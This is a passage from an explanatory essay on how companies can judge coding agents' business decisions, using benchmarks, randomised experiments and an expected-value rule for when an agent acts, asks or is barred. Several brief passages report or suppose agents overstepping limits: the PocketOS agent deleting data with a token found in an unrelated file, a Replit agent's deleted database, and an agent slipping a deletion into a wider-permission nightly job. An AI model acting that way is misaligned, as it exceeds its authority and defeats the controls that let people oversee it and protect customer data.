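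Real clients are also less helpful than simulated ones. The simulated client in the experiment by Li and colleagues already knew every requirement, and another AI system checked its replies for accuracy before the agent saw them. In the real conversations behind the projects, an average of 69% of the requirements that emerged after the initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, perhaps because the client hadn't thought of them until there was something to look at.

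The subscription company's agent could ask the head of billing whether "reduce failed renewals" means getting more customers to pay or just reporting fewer failures, and whether it may email customers. She can answer both questions. But she may not know how many more customers would eventually pay under a 21-day grace period. If she doesn't, neither her answer nor a test based on it can show that 21 days is right.

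## Whether anyone can know which action was right for a business problem

The head of billing could judge whether 21 days is the right grace period by asking whether experienced people would have chosen it, measuring what happens afterwards, or checking whether the reasoning was sound given what anyone could have known at the time. A choice can meet one of these standards and fail another.

### Why a business choice has no answer key

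Nobody can work out the right grace period in advance, the way they can work out the answers to an arithmetic exam, because the company never sees what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Suppose the agent changes the period from 7 days to 21, and a customer pays on day 12. Under the old rule, she would have lost access on day 7. She might have paid on day 6 to avoid that, signed up again a week later, or left for good.

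The company's totals have the same problem. If the company recovers 63% of failed payments in April instead of the usual 60%, the longer grace period may be the cause, or more customers may have had money that month.

Results also arrive late. The customer who paid on day 12 may cancel in June, when nobody will connect her leaving with a change made in March. Even a large mistake can take months to correct. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) describes how Microsoft replaced a yes-or-no rating question on its Office Online site with a five-star scale and lost more than 80% of the responses. It took the company eight months to detect the problem, analyse it and replace the new version.

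The company's goals can also conflict. A longer grace period may keep more customers, but it delays income and gives free service to people who never pay. The instruction "reduce failed renewals" doesn't specify how much free service is worth giving away to keep one more customer.

Finally, a good decision can turn out badly. The head of billing might extend the grace period because records show that most late payers pay within three weeks, and then lose customers because a rival halves its prices. An agent that picked 21 days without checking any records might still get a good result because many customers received a bonus that month.

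### Whether an experienced manager would have chosen the same

Agreement with an experienced person is the easiest standard to apply. OpenAI used it in SWE-Lancer, a 2025 benchmark that tests models on work that companies had paid Upwork freelancers to do. The benchmark launched with over 1,400 tasks, for which the freelancers had earned more than $1 million, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of research on agents.

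In some of the tasks the model writes code, and tests check the result. In the manager tasks it instead chooses among fixes that several freelancers proposed for the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* explains that the model receives the proposals and a copy of the code from before the fix, and has to pick the best proposal. Its answer counts as right if it matches the one a manager had already chosen. Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, the documentation for a version that anyone can run, lists 265 manager tasks among the 463 in the updated public set. All of them come from Expensify, which makes software for expense claims.

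Early models matched the manager about half the time or less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 44.9% at launch. GPT-4o scored 37% in OpenAI's original paper and 46% when Inspect Evals reran 100 of the tasks, so a model's score can vary by several points between runs. In February 2025 OpenAI reported 44% for GPT-4.5 and 51% for deep research, its agent for online research.

More recent scores are not much higher. *SWE-Manager* (Tan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports 53.2% for a small model trained to choose between proposals, and 44.2% for GPT-5. These scores aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI gave its models access to the code and GPT-5 was tested here without it. GPT-5 is also no longer a leading model, and current ones may do better. How impressive 53% is also depends on the number of proposals, since a random choice from four would be right a quarter of the time.

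### What agreement with a manager does not prove

Expensify built only the proposals its managers chose, so nobody knows whether the rejected ones would have worked better. A model is marked right only if it picks the same proposal as the manager, even if that choice was a mistake. Another manager might have chosen differently. The maintainers METR recruited would have sent back about a third of the human fixes that their own projects had already accepted.

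An experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests that closer agreement with human managers doesn't always lead to more working code. Several agents proposed ways to fix a problem, a "manager" model picked one and refined it, and another agent wrote the code. With the model that Tan and colleagues had trained as the manager, this arrangement solved 55.6% of SWE-Lancer's coding tasks, 7.1 percentage points more than an agent working without a chosen proposal. It did equally well with GPT-5 as the manager, even though the trained model agreed with human managers nine points more often than GPT-5 did. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of choosing a proposal, because the manager model also rewrote the one it picked.

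The manager tasks probably contain few management decisions of the kind that matter to the head of billing. Tan and colleagues examined 339 real choices between proposals, which they had collected from public projects by a method similar to OpenAI's. Two researchers independently recorded the main reason the reviewer gave for each choice, and they agreed in 92% of cases. The main reason was risk in 42.8% of cases, such as preferring a small change that was unlikely to break anything. It was how thoroughly the proposal dealt with the cause of the problem in 29.2%, and how easy the code would be to maintain in 16.2%. The main reason was product design and what users would expect in only 7.7%.

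Those shares may understate how often taste or business priorities decide the matter, because Tan and colleagues left out discussions in which the reviewer gave no clear reason. Still, a model could do well on such choices without having to decide questions such as whether to give customers two more weeks of credit.

The model in a manager task also chooses from a list of options. The subscription company's agent had to think of its own remedies, and the best one may have been one it didn't consider, such as fixing a confusing page where customers update their card details. A score for choosing from a list can't show whether an agent would have thought of such a remedy.

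Asking experienced people is still useful, because the company can do it before acting and because they know things nobody has written down. If the head of billing describes the 21-day plan to five people who have run billing departments and four of them object, she should find out why before going ahead. She may learn more from their reasons than from the vote, since she can check whether the reasons apply to her own customers.

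### Trying both options on customers

A randomised experiment comes closest to showing what would have happened without a change. The company assigns each customer at random to the old version or the new one, runs both over the same period, and compares them on a measure it chose beforehand. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in every other way, including ways nobody thought to record. If the results differ by more than chance can plausibly explain, the change caused the difference.

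Without random assignment, comparing the weeks before and after a change can be misleading, as Kohavi and colleagues showed with data from a property website. In a two-week experiment with both versions running side by side, the new version did 2.06% better. Had the site used the old version in the first week and the new one in the second, the new version would have appeared to do 11.38% better, mostly because of differences between the two weeks.

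Experiments also show how often experts are right. Kohavi and colleagues report that, of the tested ideas that someone at Microsoft thought were good enough to build, about a third improved the measure they were meant to improve, about a third made no significant difference, and about a third made it worse.

Other companies report similar or lower rates. Google ran about 12,000 randomised experiments in 2009, and only about 10% of them led to business changes, according to a book by Jim Manzi quoted in Kohavi (2012). Fewer than a third of ideas succeed at Microsoft's search engine, and Bing (2013) links this to the site already being well optimised. Product Growth, a newsletter that draws on Kohavi's later work, puts the rate at 10% to 15% for Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix and Bing, and at 8% for a team at Airbnb.

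People are also bad at predicting the results. Before one of Microsoft's experiments, 21 people guessed which of six designs for a house-search box would win. Three were right, about as many as you'd expect from random guessing. Kohavi's team later offered a shirt to anyone who could predict the results of six out of eight experiments, with three possible answers for each. More than 200 people entered and nobody won. They got 2.3 right on average, while random guessing would have got about 2.7. The team wanted to convince colleagues that they were poor at predicting, so it may well have picked experiments with surprising results.

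The success rates have weaknesses too. Teams may test mainly the ideas they are least sure of, although Kohavi and colleagues say that Amazon commonly tested every new feature and still had a success rate below 50%. Some ideas may have helped by an amount too small for their experiments to detect. The figures come mostly from people who build or promote experimentation systems, and they describe large websites, many as they were more than a decade ago.

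None of those experiments tested an AI agent's ideas, so the subscription company can't use the figures to estimate how often its agent will be right. But they suggest that a manager's confidence is weak evidence that a product idea will work. An agent that learned to agree with confident managers would be wrong about as often as they are.

### Testing the 21-day grace period

Suppose the subscription company recovers 60% of failed payments within 30 days and hopes that a 21-day grace period will raise this to 62%. It randomly assigns each customer whose payment fails a grace period of 7 or 21 days. It should count payments over the same 30 days in both groups. If it counted only until the grace period ended, the 21-day group would have two more weeks to pay.

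The usual approximation for the number of cases needed in each group is *n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², where *p* is the current recovery rate and *d* is the smallest gain the company wants to detect. The 16 comes from the conventions that the experiment should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d* and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. To meet both, *d* has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, which measures how much the difference between the groups varies by chance. The square of the standard error is 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so solving for *n* gives a factor of 2 × 2.8², which is roughly 16.

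For the renewals, this gives 16 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.02² = 9,600 cases per group, or 19,200 in total. If 1,200 payments fail each month, the experiment takes 16 months. By then the company may have changed its prices, and the vendor may have replaced the model. A company with 100,000 failed payments a month would have enough cases within a week.

The company would need more cases to detect a smaller gain. To detect a gain of 5 points, it would need 1,536 cases per group, which it could collect in under three months. To detect a gain of 1 point, it would need 38,400 cases per group, which would take more than five years to collect.

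The company could stop after three months, with 1,800 cases in each group, and accept a less certain answer. If the 21-day group had done 2 points better, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 5. The head of billing couldn't conclude that the longer period works, but she could be fairly sure that it hadn't badly reduced the number of people who pay.

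Suppose instead that the company runs the experiment for the full 16 months and gets the 2-point improvement it hoped for, with 192 more customers paying in the 21-day group than in the 7-day group. Because the company kept retrying cards for longer, it also charged some customers on day 19, when they thought their subscription had ended. Each of those unwelcome charges counts as a success in the recovery rate, although 144 people complained in the 21-day group, compared with 96 in the 7-day group.

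The company would notice the extra complaints only if somebody had counted them by group. *A Dirty Dozen*, by Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, describes choosing the right measures as one of the main difficulties of such experiments, and adds that Microsoft's teams repeatedly misread good measures too. Counting complaints also misses customers who don't complain to the company but warn their friends against it.

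### Counting code instead of results

A company that finds results hard to measure can count its programmers' output instead. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

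Some of that increase may have had other causes. He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI tools with how output changed over the same months for coworkers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level, at the company's April 2026 level of use. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so this wasn't a randomised experiment. Two other statistical methods gave smaller average effects that could be due to chance.

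Developers don't seem to have inflated the count of pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number that added features grew faster than the number for routine maintenance. The number that fixed bugs grew faster still, to about 2.6 times as many per developer, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or faults in new AI-written code. They say their checks "do not show the value of the added code".

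So the study is good evidence that developers at this company finished more pieces of work, but it doesn't show whether customers benefited. If the subscription company used the same measure, changing the grace period from 7 days to 21 and later changing it back would count as two pull requests. People also had fewer chances to object to a bad choice, because the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

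*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the effects of AI tools beyond writing code to releasing software. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matches each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, including agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). But they contributed to only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (packaged versions that people can install).

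Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. If a team writes code three times as fast but tests and releases it at the old speed, most of the extra code has to wait.

They also looked at app stores. Apple's store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month until early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Yet the new apps as a group didn't attract more ratings in their first three months than earlier groups had. New apps for Android phones and the Chrome browser didn't attract more downloads either. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

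These figures show that large gains in writing code have not so far brought matching gains in software that people use. They can't show that the new apps are bad, because good apps may also go unnoticed when so many appear at once. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which includes most billing systems. Downloads wouldn't show whether that software is good, since the subscription company's customers get its renewals program either way.

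### Whether the reasoning was sound

A company often can't wait 16 months for a result, and it makes many of its choices only once. It can still check whether the decision-maker used the available facts, considered the alternatives and judged the chances sensibly. American courts judge company directors in much the same way. Under the "business judgment rule", they generally don't penalise directors for a decision that turned out badly, as long as the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest.

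Suppose the 21-day grace period will gain the company $2,000 a month if it works and lose it $500 a month if it doesn't, and the agent estimates a 60% chance that it will work. The average gain is then 0.6 × $2,000 − 0.4 × $500 = $1,000 a month, so the change is a good bet, even though it has a 40% chance of losing money.

The head of billing can question this reasoning before she has any results. Microsoft's record suggests that one in three is a more realistic chance of success than 60%. At those odds the average gain is still about $330 a month, so the argument holds even if the agent was too optimistic, and fails only if the chance is below 20%. She might also ask where the $2,000 came from, and notice that the calculation leaves out complaints.

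She should also ask what the agent could easily have found out, because an agent judged only on what it knew could justify almost anything by not looking. If it never checked how the company's reports count failed renewals, its reasoning was poor even if the arithmetic was right.

An agent's written reasons may not be why it made its choice, as with the Replit agent's "confession". That matters less here than when investigating a deleted database, because the head of billing can judge whether an argument supports a 21-day grace period without knowing whether that argument led the agent to propose it.

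A bigger danger is that a language model can write a convincing case for almost any number of days, so the 60% may only sound plausible. The company can check by having the agent record a forecast with every change and comparing the forecasts with what happens. If the forecasts are accurate, about 60 of every 100 changes given a 60% chance will work. This takes a long time, and somebody has to measure the result of each change, so judging an agent's reasoning well also depends on measured results.

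Kohavi and colleagues describe a case at Amazon in which the standards conflicted. Greg Linden, an engineer, built a prototype that recommended products based on what was in a customer's shopping cart. A senior vice-president of marketing opposed it because it might distract people from paying, and Linden was told to stop. He ran a randomised experiment anyway, and the feature proved highly beneficial.

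If a benchmark had used that vice-president's choices as its answer key, a model that recommended Linden's idea would have been marked wrong, even though the measured results supported the idea. Linden also had a good reason to run the experiment, since both sides were guessing and a cheap test could settle the matter. But he didn't have permission, and the good result didn't change that. A coding agent that ran a forbidden experiment on the subscription company's customers would likewise have exceeded its authority, even if renewals rose.

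### When people disagree about whose interests count

People can agree on what a longer grace period will do and still disagree about whether to adopt it. In the imagined experiment, the company gained 192 renewals and received 48 more complaints, or one complaint for every four renewals. The head of billing may think that is worthwhile, while the head of customer support, whose staff have to answer the complaints, may not. A larger experiment would give them more precise numbers, but they could still disagree about how much a complaint matters compared with a renewal.

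Companies sometimes deal with this by measuring every effect in money. Microsoft's advertising staff wanted to add three offers to the MSN home page, which they expected to earn tens of thousands of dollars a day. More advertising could make the page worse for users. According to Kohavi and colleagues, the teams agreed on a value for each click the page might lose, then showed the offers to 5% of American users for 12 days. Clicks fell by only 0.35%, but the lost clicks were worth more than the offers would have earned, so Microsoft dropped the idea.

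Agreeing on a price for a click meant that an experiment could resolve most of that dispute. But the price was what a click was worth to Microsoft. If the offers had annoyed users without changing how often they clicked, the annoyance would not have affected the result. Whoever chooses an experiment's measure can therefore settle a conflict between the company and its customers without noticing it.

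An agent can help separate the facts in such a dispute from the rest. It can report that the 21-day period is better unless one extra complaint matters more than four renewals. The two managers may then find that they agree, because neither thinks a complaint is that serious. If they still disagree, the agent has no further facts to offer, and someone has to decide how much complaints matter.

Within the company, that decision belongs to whoever has authority over both conflicting goals. The head of billing could make it alone if renewals and complaints were both her job. Since they aren't, it belongs to someone above both managers, such as the chief executive, or to the board if a lot of money is at stake. They could also decide in advance, for example by telling the agent to accept no more than one extra complaint for every ten renewals gained. The engineers who run the experiment don't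 have this authority just because they know the statistics, and neither does the vendor that chose the agent's default settings.

The chief executive can't settle everything, because customers also have interests and don't work for the company. Consumer law and the subscription contract protect some of those interests regardless of what the company prefers, for example by limiting when it may charge a card. Customers can also complain or leave, but someone short of money may not notice the charge until the rent payment fails. Within the law and the contract, the company is entitled to decide how hard to press people who can't pay, but its decision may still be unfair to them.

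## When an agent should act, ask or be barred from acting

Even if the subscription company's managers agree on how much a complaint matters, its agent takes hundreds of steps a day, too many to ask a manager about each one. The company can sort those steps by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how easily a person could spot it beforehand. The agent then takes some actions by itself, asks before taking others, and has no means of taking the rest.

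### The expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing

Software designers faced the choice between acting and asking long before coding agents existed. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and could open the calendar and fill in an appointment. LookOut estimated from a message's wording how likely the user was to want this. It then did nothing, asked, or went ahead, whichever had the highest expected value, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

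Suppose, with invented values, that doing what the user wants is worth 1, whether that means opening the calendar or leaving them alone, and getting it wrong is worth 0. Asking is worth 0.9 either way, because a question is a small nuisance. If *g* is the probability that the user wants an appointment, opening the calendar is worth *g* on average and doing nothing is worth 1 − *g*. So LookOut should do nothing when *g* is below 10%, open the calendar when it is above 90%, and ask in between.

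These thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so LookOut should be surer that the user wants one before opening it. Users could also set the two thresholds themselves without assigning values to the possible outcomes.

LookOut's problem was easier than a coding agent's. Users could immediately close a calendar they didn't want, and when LookOut asked about an appointment, they knew whether they wanted one. A coding agent that deletes accounts can do permanent harm, and the employee who approves the deletion may not notice that it is wrong.

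### Levels of automation and autonomy

Another approach is to grade how much a machine does without a person. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such grading to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far, with separate grades for four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The subscription company could let its agent read every failed payment and look for patterns on its own, but have an engineer choose the new retry schedule and put it live.

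Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing part of it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which 30 people did a simulated control task. They performed best when a working machine carried out the actions, but when it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well. A billing team that leaves every deletion to an agent might likewise struggle to repair a bad one.

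*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user.

| User's role | What the agent does | The retry schedule, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request | The employee plans the change and asks for a database query |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | The employee picks the days, the agent writes the code, and the employee can take over |
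| Consultant | Leads, and asks for advice and preferences | The agent plans the change and asks how many retries customers will tolerate |
| Approver | Asks only when stuck or before consequential actions | The agent picks the days and asks before the change goes live |
| Observer | Takes no input from the user | The employee can read the log or switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from its capability. A designer can require even an excellent agent to consult its user at every step. They also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent with only a calculator has little agency, even if it works all day without supervision. The subscription company could therefore remove the agent's ability to delete accounts and let it work alone on everything else.

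An agent's autonomy level should vary with the task, because the same agent may fix a spelling mistake and then try to delete accounts. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) assigns levels by task and context. For the approver level to work, someone must know which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may find this hard to determine. In a pilot of Wu and colleagues' survey, participants found the levels difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers switched to a plain five-point scale.

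### A rule for when to ask

A calculation can help a company decide which actions an agent should ask about first. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the irreversible loss if it is, *q* the share of errors that a reviewer would catch, and *c* the cost of asking.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected cost is *pL*. If it asks, the company pays *c*, and the reviewer misses a share 1 − *q* of the errors, so the expected cost is *c* + (1 − *q*)*pL*. Asking is therefore cheaper when *qpL* is more than *c*.

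Suppose that each question takes $5 of an employee's time. The other figures below are also invented.

| Action | *p* | *L* | *q* | Loss prevented by asking, *qpL* | Loss left after asking, (1 − *q*)*pL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the page for updating card details | 1% | $200 | 0.8 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Email 40,000 customers | 2% | $20,000 | 0.9 | $360 | $40 |
| Delete duplicate accounts | 0.1% | $500,000 | 0.2 | $100 | $400 |

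The agent should reword the page without asking, because asking would cost $5 and prevent only $1.60 of expected loss. It should ask before sending the email. An employee can read one message in a minute and would probably notice an unauthorised discount, so asking removes most of the risk.

The agent should also ask before deleting accounts, since $100 is far more than $5. But the employee who reads the database command will miss most errors, so $400 of expected loss remains. If having the agent do the job saves $100 of someone's time, the company would do better to bar the agent from deleting accounts. This assumes that a person doing the job by hand would make fewer or smaller mistakes. If they would use the same faulty definition of a duplicate, barring the agent would do little to reduce the loss.

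Delaying the deletion helps whoever requests it. Suppose the company hides deleted accounts for 30 days before erasing them, and somebody notices nine out of ten mistakes in that time. Leaving aside the cost of restoring accounts, the expected loss falls from $500 to $50. Asking is still just worthwhile, because it costs $5 and prevents $10 of that loss. The agent can now do the job at an expected cost of $45, including the question, and the company still comes out ahead.

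The cost of asking should include any harm done while the agent waits. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) note in *Automation and Human Performance in Aviation* that an earlier expected-value comparison of people and machines considered only how accurate their decisions were. Speed can matter too, as when an engine fails just before take-off. If the renewals program starts double-charging customers at 3 a.m., an agent that waits until morning for permission to pause it could cost the company much more than $5.

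### Wrong estimates and tired reviewers

A small error in estimating *p* can change whether the agent should ask about the page, but not whether it should ask about the deletion. Asking about the page is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 5 / (0.8 × 200), or about 3%. An agent that believes it makes one mistake in 100 such edits won't ask, but it should if it actually makes one in 25. Asking about the deletion is worthwhile even if *p* is only 0.005%, a twentieth of the estimate. If *p* is ten times the estimate, the agent should still ask, but the loss remaining after asking rises from $400 to $4,000, which greatly strengthens the case for barring the deletion.

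The rule becomes more dangerous when the reviewer has stopped reading the requests. If they catch only 1% of bad deletions, asking prevents just $5 of the $500 expected loss and is no longer worth the trouble. A company that applied the rule mechanically would then let the agent delete accounts without asking and bear the full expected loss. When asking doesn't work and the possible loss is large, the company should bar the action or make it reversible.

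Asking too often can make reviewers less attentive. Suppose that 30 questions about wording tire the employee, who then catches 10% of bad deletions instead of 20%. The questions prevent $48 of expected loss from bad wording, but they cost the company $150 and raise the expected loss from a single deletion by $50. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that developers read requests less closely as the number of requests grows, and leave this for others to test.

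### What developers want to approve

Developers' preferences only partly follow this logic. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at Microsoft about where they did and did not want AI in their work. They took 1,535 statements about particular tasks from 448 people's written answers and rated each on a five-level scale by the most freedom the person would give AI. In 74% of the statements, developers wanted AI to have no role, to make suggestions only, or to produce work that took effect only after they approved it. In another 10%, they would let AI go ahead if they could veto the result, and in 16% they accepted full automation.

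Some differences between tasks fit the rule. Developers' odds of accepting more autonomy were 58% lower for design and planning than for coding, because they thought mistakes in design and planning were hard to reverse. One wrote that a misunderstanding there "can derail entire projects". The odds were 67% higher than for coding in testing, code review and security work, where checking is already part of the job.

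Developers' willingness to let AI decide without their approval also varied for reasons that have little to do with what a mistake would cost. They were less willing on tasks they identified with and enjoyed. Those with a higher tolerance for risk were more willing, but an engineer's risk tolerance doesn't change what a deleted database costs the company. Developers were also more willing on demanding tasks. A busy person's time is more valuable, which is a reason to ask them less often, but they may also catch fewer errors, so the company has more need of limits that don't depend on them.

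Developers who felt accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all, but accountability had no clear effect on whether they would let AI act without their approval. A company that relies on the delegation principle therefore can't assume that people who know they are accountable for a task will insist on approving the AI's actions.

Choudhuri and colleagues had three language models classify the answers. Two researchers checked the answers of a sample of 67 participants and agreed closely with the models' classifications. The study excluded another 412 respondents who had written nothing of substance. All the developers worked for one company that strongly encourages AI use, and they described what they would accept, which may differ from what they do.

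Wu and colleagues asked developers why they had stepped in, in practice, when using an agent. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than the developer requested (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. That may be because such commands are rarer or developers don't notice them.

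When asked where an agent should stop and check with them, 65% of developers chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions. The rule supports both, since *L* is large in critical code and *p* is large when the agent has to guess. Developers who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task were more likely to want questions about ambiguous instructions (66%, compared with 40% of the others). Having stepped in to stop a risky command was not clearly linked to wanting any particular kind of check.

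In practice, an agent's freedom depends much more on the developer than on the task. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities explained 2.1%. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be partly because many agents apply the same permissions to a whole session or project. Developers who gave agents more freedom were no more likely to use safeguards. Wu and colleagues therefore advise teams to agree on which actions the agent may take freely, which need approval, and who checks the effects. They also suggest that the makers of agents block some actions altogether.

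Wu and colleagues also asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy. In 66% of the 175 answers, developers asked for more reliable agents, which would lower *p*. But in 59%, they asked for at least one of three other things: agents that are observable, so that people can see what they do and why (35%); bounded by permissions and other limits (34%); or reversible, so that people can contain or undo mistakes (19%). One developer would give an agent broad freedom if it could not easily cause a "large, silent failure".

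### Instructions and enforced limits

A company can write "never delete customer accounts" in the agent's instructions, or it can give the agent a database login without permission to delete them. The instruction makes the model less likely to issue a delete command, but if it issues one anyway, the harness may still run it. With the restricted login, the database rejects the command.

*The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), by a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends giving agents written instructions but warns that agents may not follow them, and that the instructions work less reliably as a session gets longer. These observations come from one person's work with early 2025 tools, and newer models may follow instructions better. An instruction lowers *p* in the rule by an unknown amount, while an enforced limit can bring it close to zero for the actions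 it covers.

Companies already use several such limits to protect themselves from human mistakes:

- **Narrow access rights.** The agent's login can read payment records and propose code changes but can't delete accounts. The email service can refuse to send more than 100 messages a day from the agent's account, which would leave it free to send test messages.
- **Separate test systems.** The agent works on a copy containing invented customers, with no login for the live database. A wrong command then destroys nothing that matters.
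- **Recoverable deletion.** The system hides deleted records for a fixed period before erasing them, and only a person with a different login can shorten it.

An agent may be able to get around any of these controls. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data used a powerful token it had found in an unrelated file, so restricting an agent's own login achieves little if it can read somebody else's. An agent that can't delete accounts might also add a deletion to a nightly program with wider permissions. The company has to keep other logins out of the agent's reach and have someone review changes to programs with wider permissions than the agent has.

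Enforced limits also block some useful actions. If an engineer has to step in ten times a day to do jobs the agent can't, somebody will probably widen its access, and the company may forget to narrow it again. Limits are easier to keep when they cover only the few actions that could do serious damage.

Most access rights concern technical operations, so they treat a sensible grace period and a foolish one the same way. But a company can enforce a business decision once somebody has made it. The head of billing might let the agent choose any grace period from 5 to 10 days on its own and have the system reject anything else. The agent could then set 21 days only if she changed the range first.

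### Many small changes can add up

Dividing decisions by their stakes can miss a large change made in small steps. Suppose the agent adds one day to the grace period each month, and asking about each extra day would prevent only $3 of expected loss. Because a question costs $5, the agent never asks, and after 14 months the period has grown from 7 days to 21. Each change was easy to undo at first, but undoing all 14 is harder because customers have got used to paying late.

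The company can deal with this by applying the rule to the total change since a person last approved the setting. Two extra days add up to $6 of preventable loss, which justifies asking one question, so the system should stop the agent at the second day.

That works for a number in a settings file, but it is harder when small changes are spread across a program and no single edit would justify a question. The Thoughtworks technologist found that agents sometimes duplicated code or made it needlessly complicated, and thought a team might discover such problems only weeks or months later. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. A team can track some of this automatically, such as how much code is duplicated, and have an engineer review the whole program every few months. It may still discover too late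 that several individually harmless changes have together made the billing system hard to repair.

### Nobody knows the chance of a mistake in advance

The rule also seems to require a value for *p*, which nobody knows. An agent can estimate it, and developers want to be told when an agent is unsure. In *What Should I Do?* (2026), 90% of those who rated a guideline on automating routine checks agreed with it, and the guideline included having AI state its uncertainty. But an agent that has misunderstood the task may be confident and wrong. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested were barely less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake could damage live systems.

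For frequent, minor actions, the company can use its records to estimate how often people will have to reverse what the agent does. If they had to reverse 5 of its last 500 wording changes, 1% is a reasonable estimate for such changes, at least until the vendor replaces the model.

Records are much less help with rare disasters. If an agent has made 1,000 deletions without a mistake, a standard statistical approximation puts the highest plausible error rate at 3 / 1,000, or 0.3%. At that rate, $1,200 of expected loss would remain after asking about each deletion. To show that asking is unnecessary, the company would need to show an error rate below 0.005%, which would take about 60,000 deletions without a mistake. Few companies would ever have that many, and they would have to start counting again with each new model.

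However, the company often doesn't need a precise figure for *p*. The agent should ask before deleting accounts if *p* is 1%, and also if it is 0.01%, so the head of billing only has to judge whether *p* is above or below the threshold. As Horvitz noted, designers and users can also set thresholds directly. If nobody can estimate *p* even roughly, the company can reduce *L* with a 30-day delay, which limits the damage however often the agent is wrong.

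The same approach helps with the grace period. Asking the head of billing may not catch a mistake there, because the head of billing doesn't know the right number either. Horvitz recommended that a program unsure of its user's goals prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly. The agent could propose trying 21 days on a small share of customers for a month, which limits what the company can lose. The head of billing would still have to decide whose losses to include in *L*, because a customer whose rent payment fails suffers a loss that may never appear in the company's accounts.
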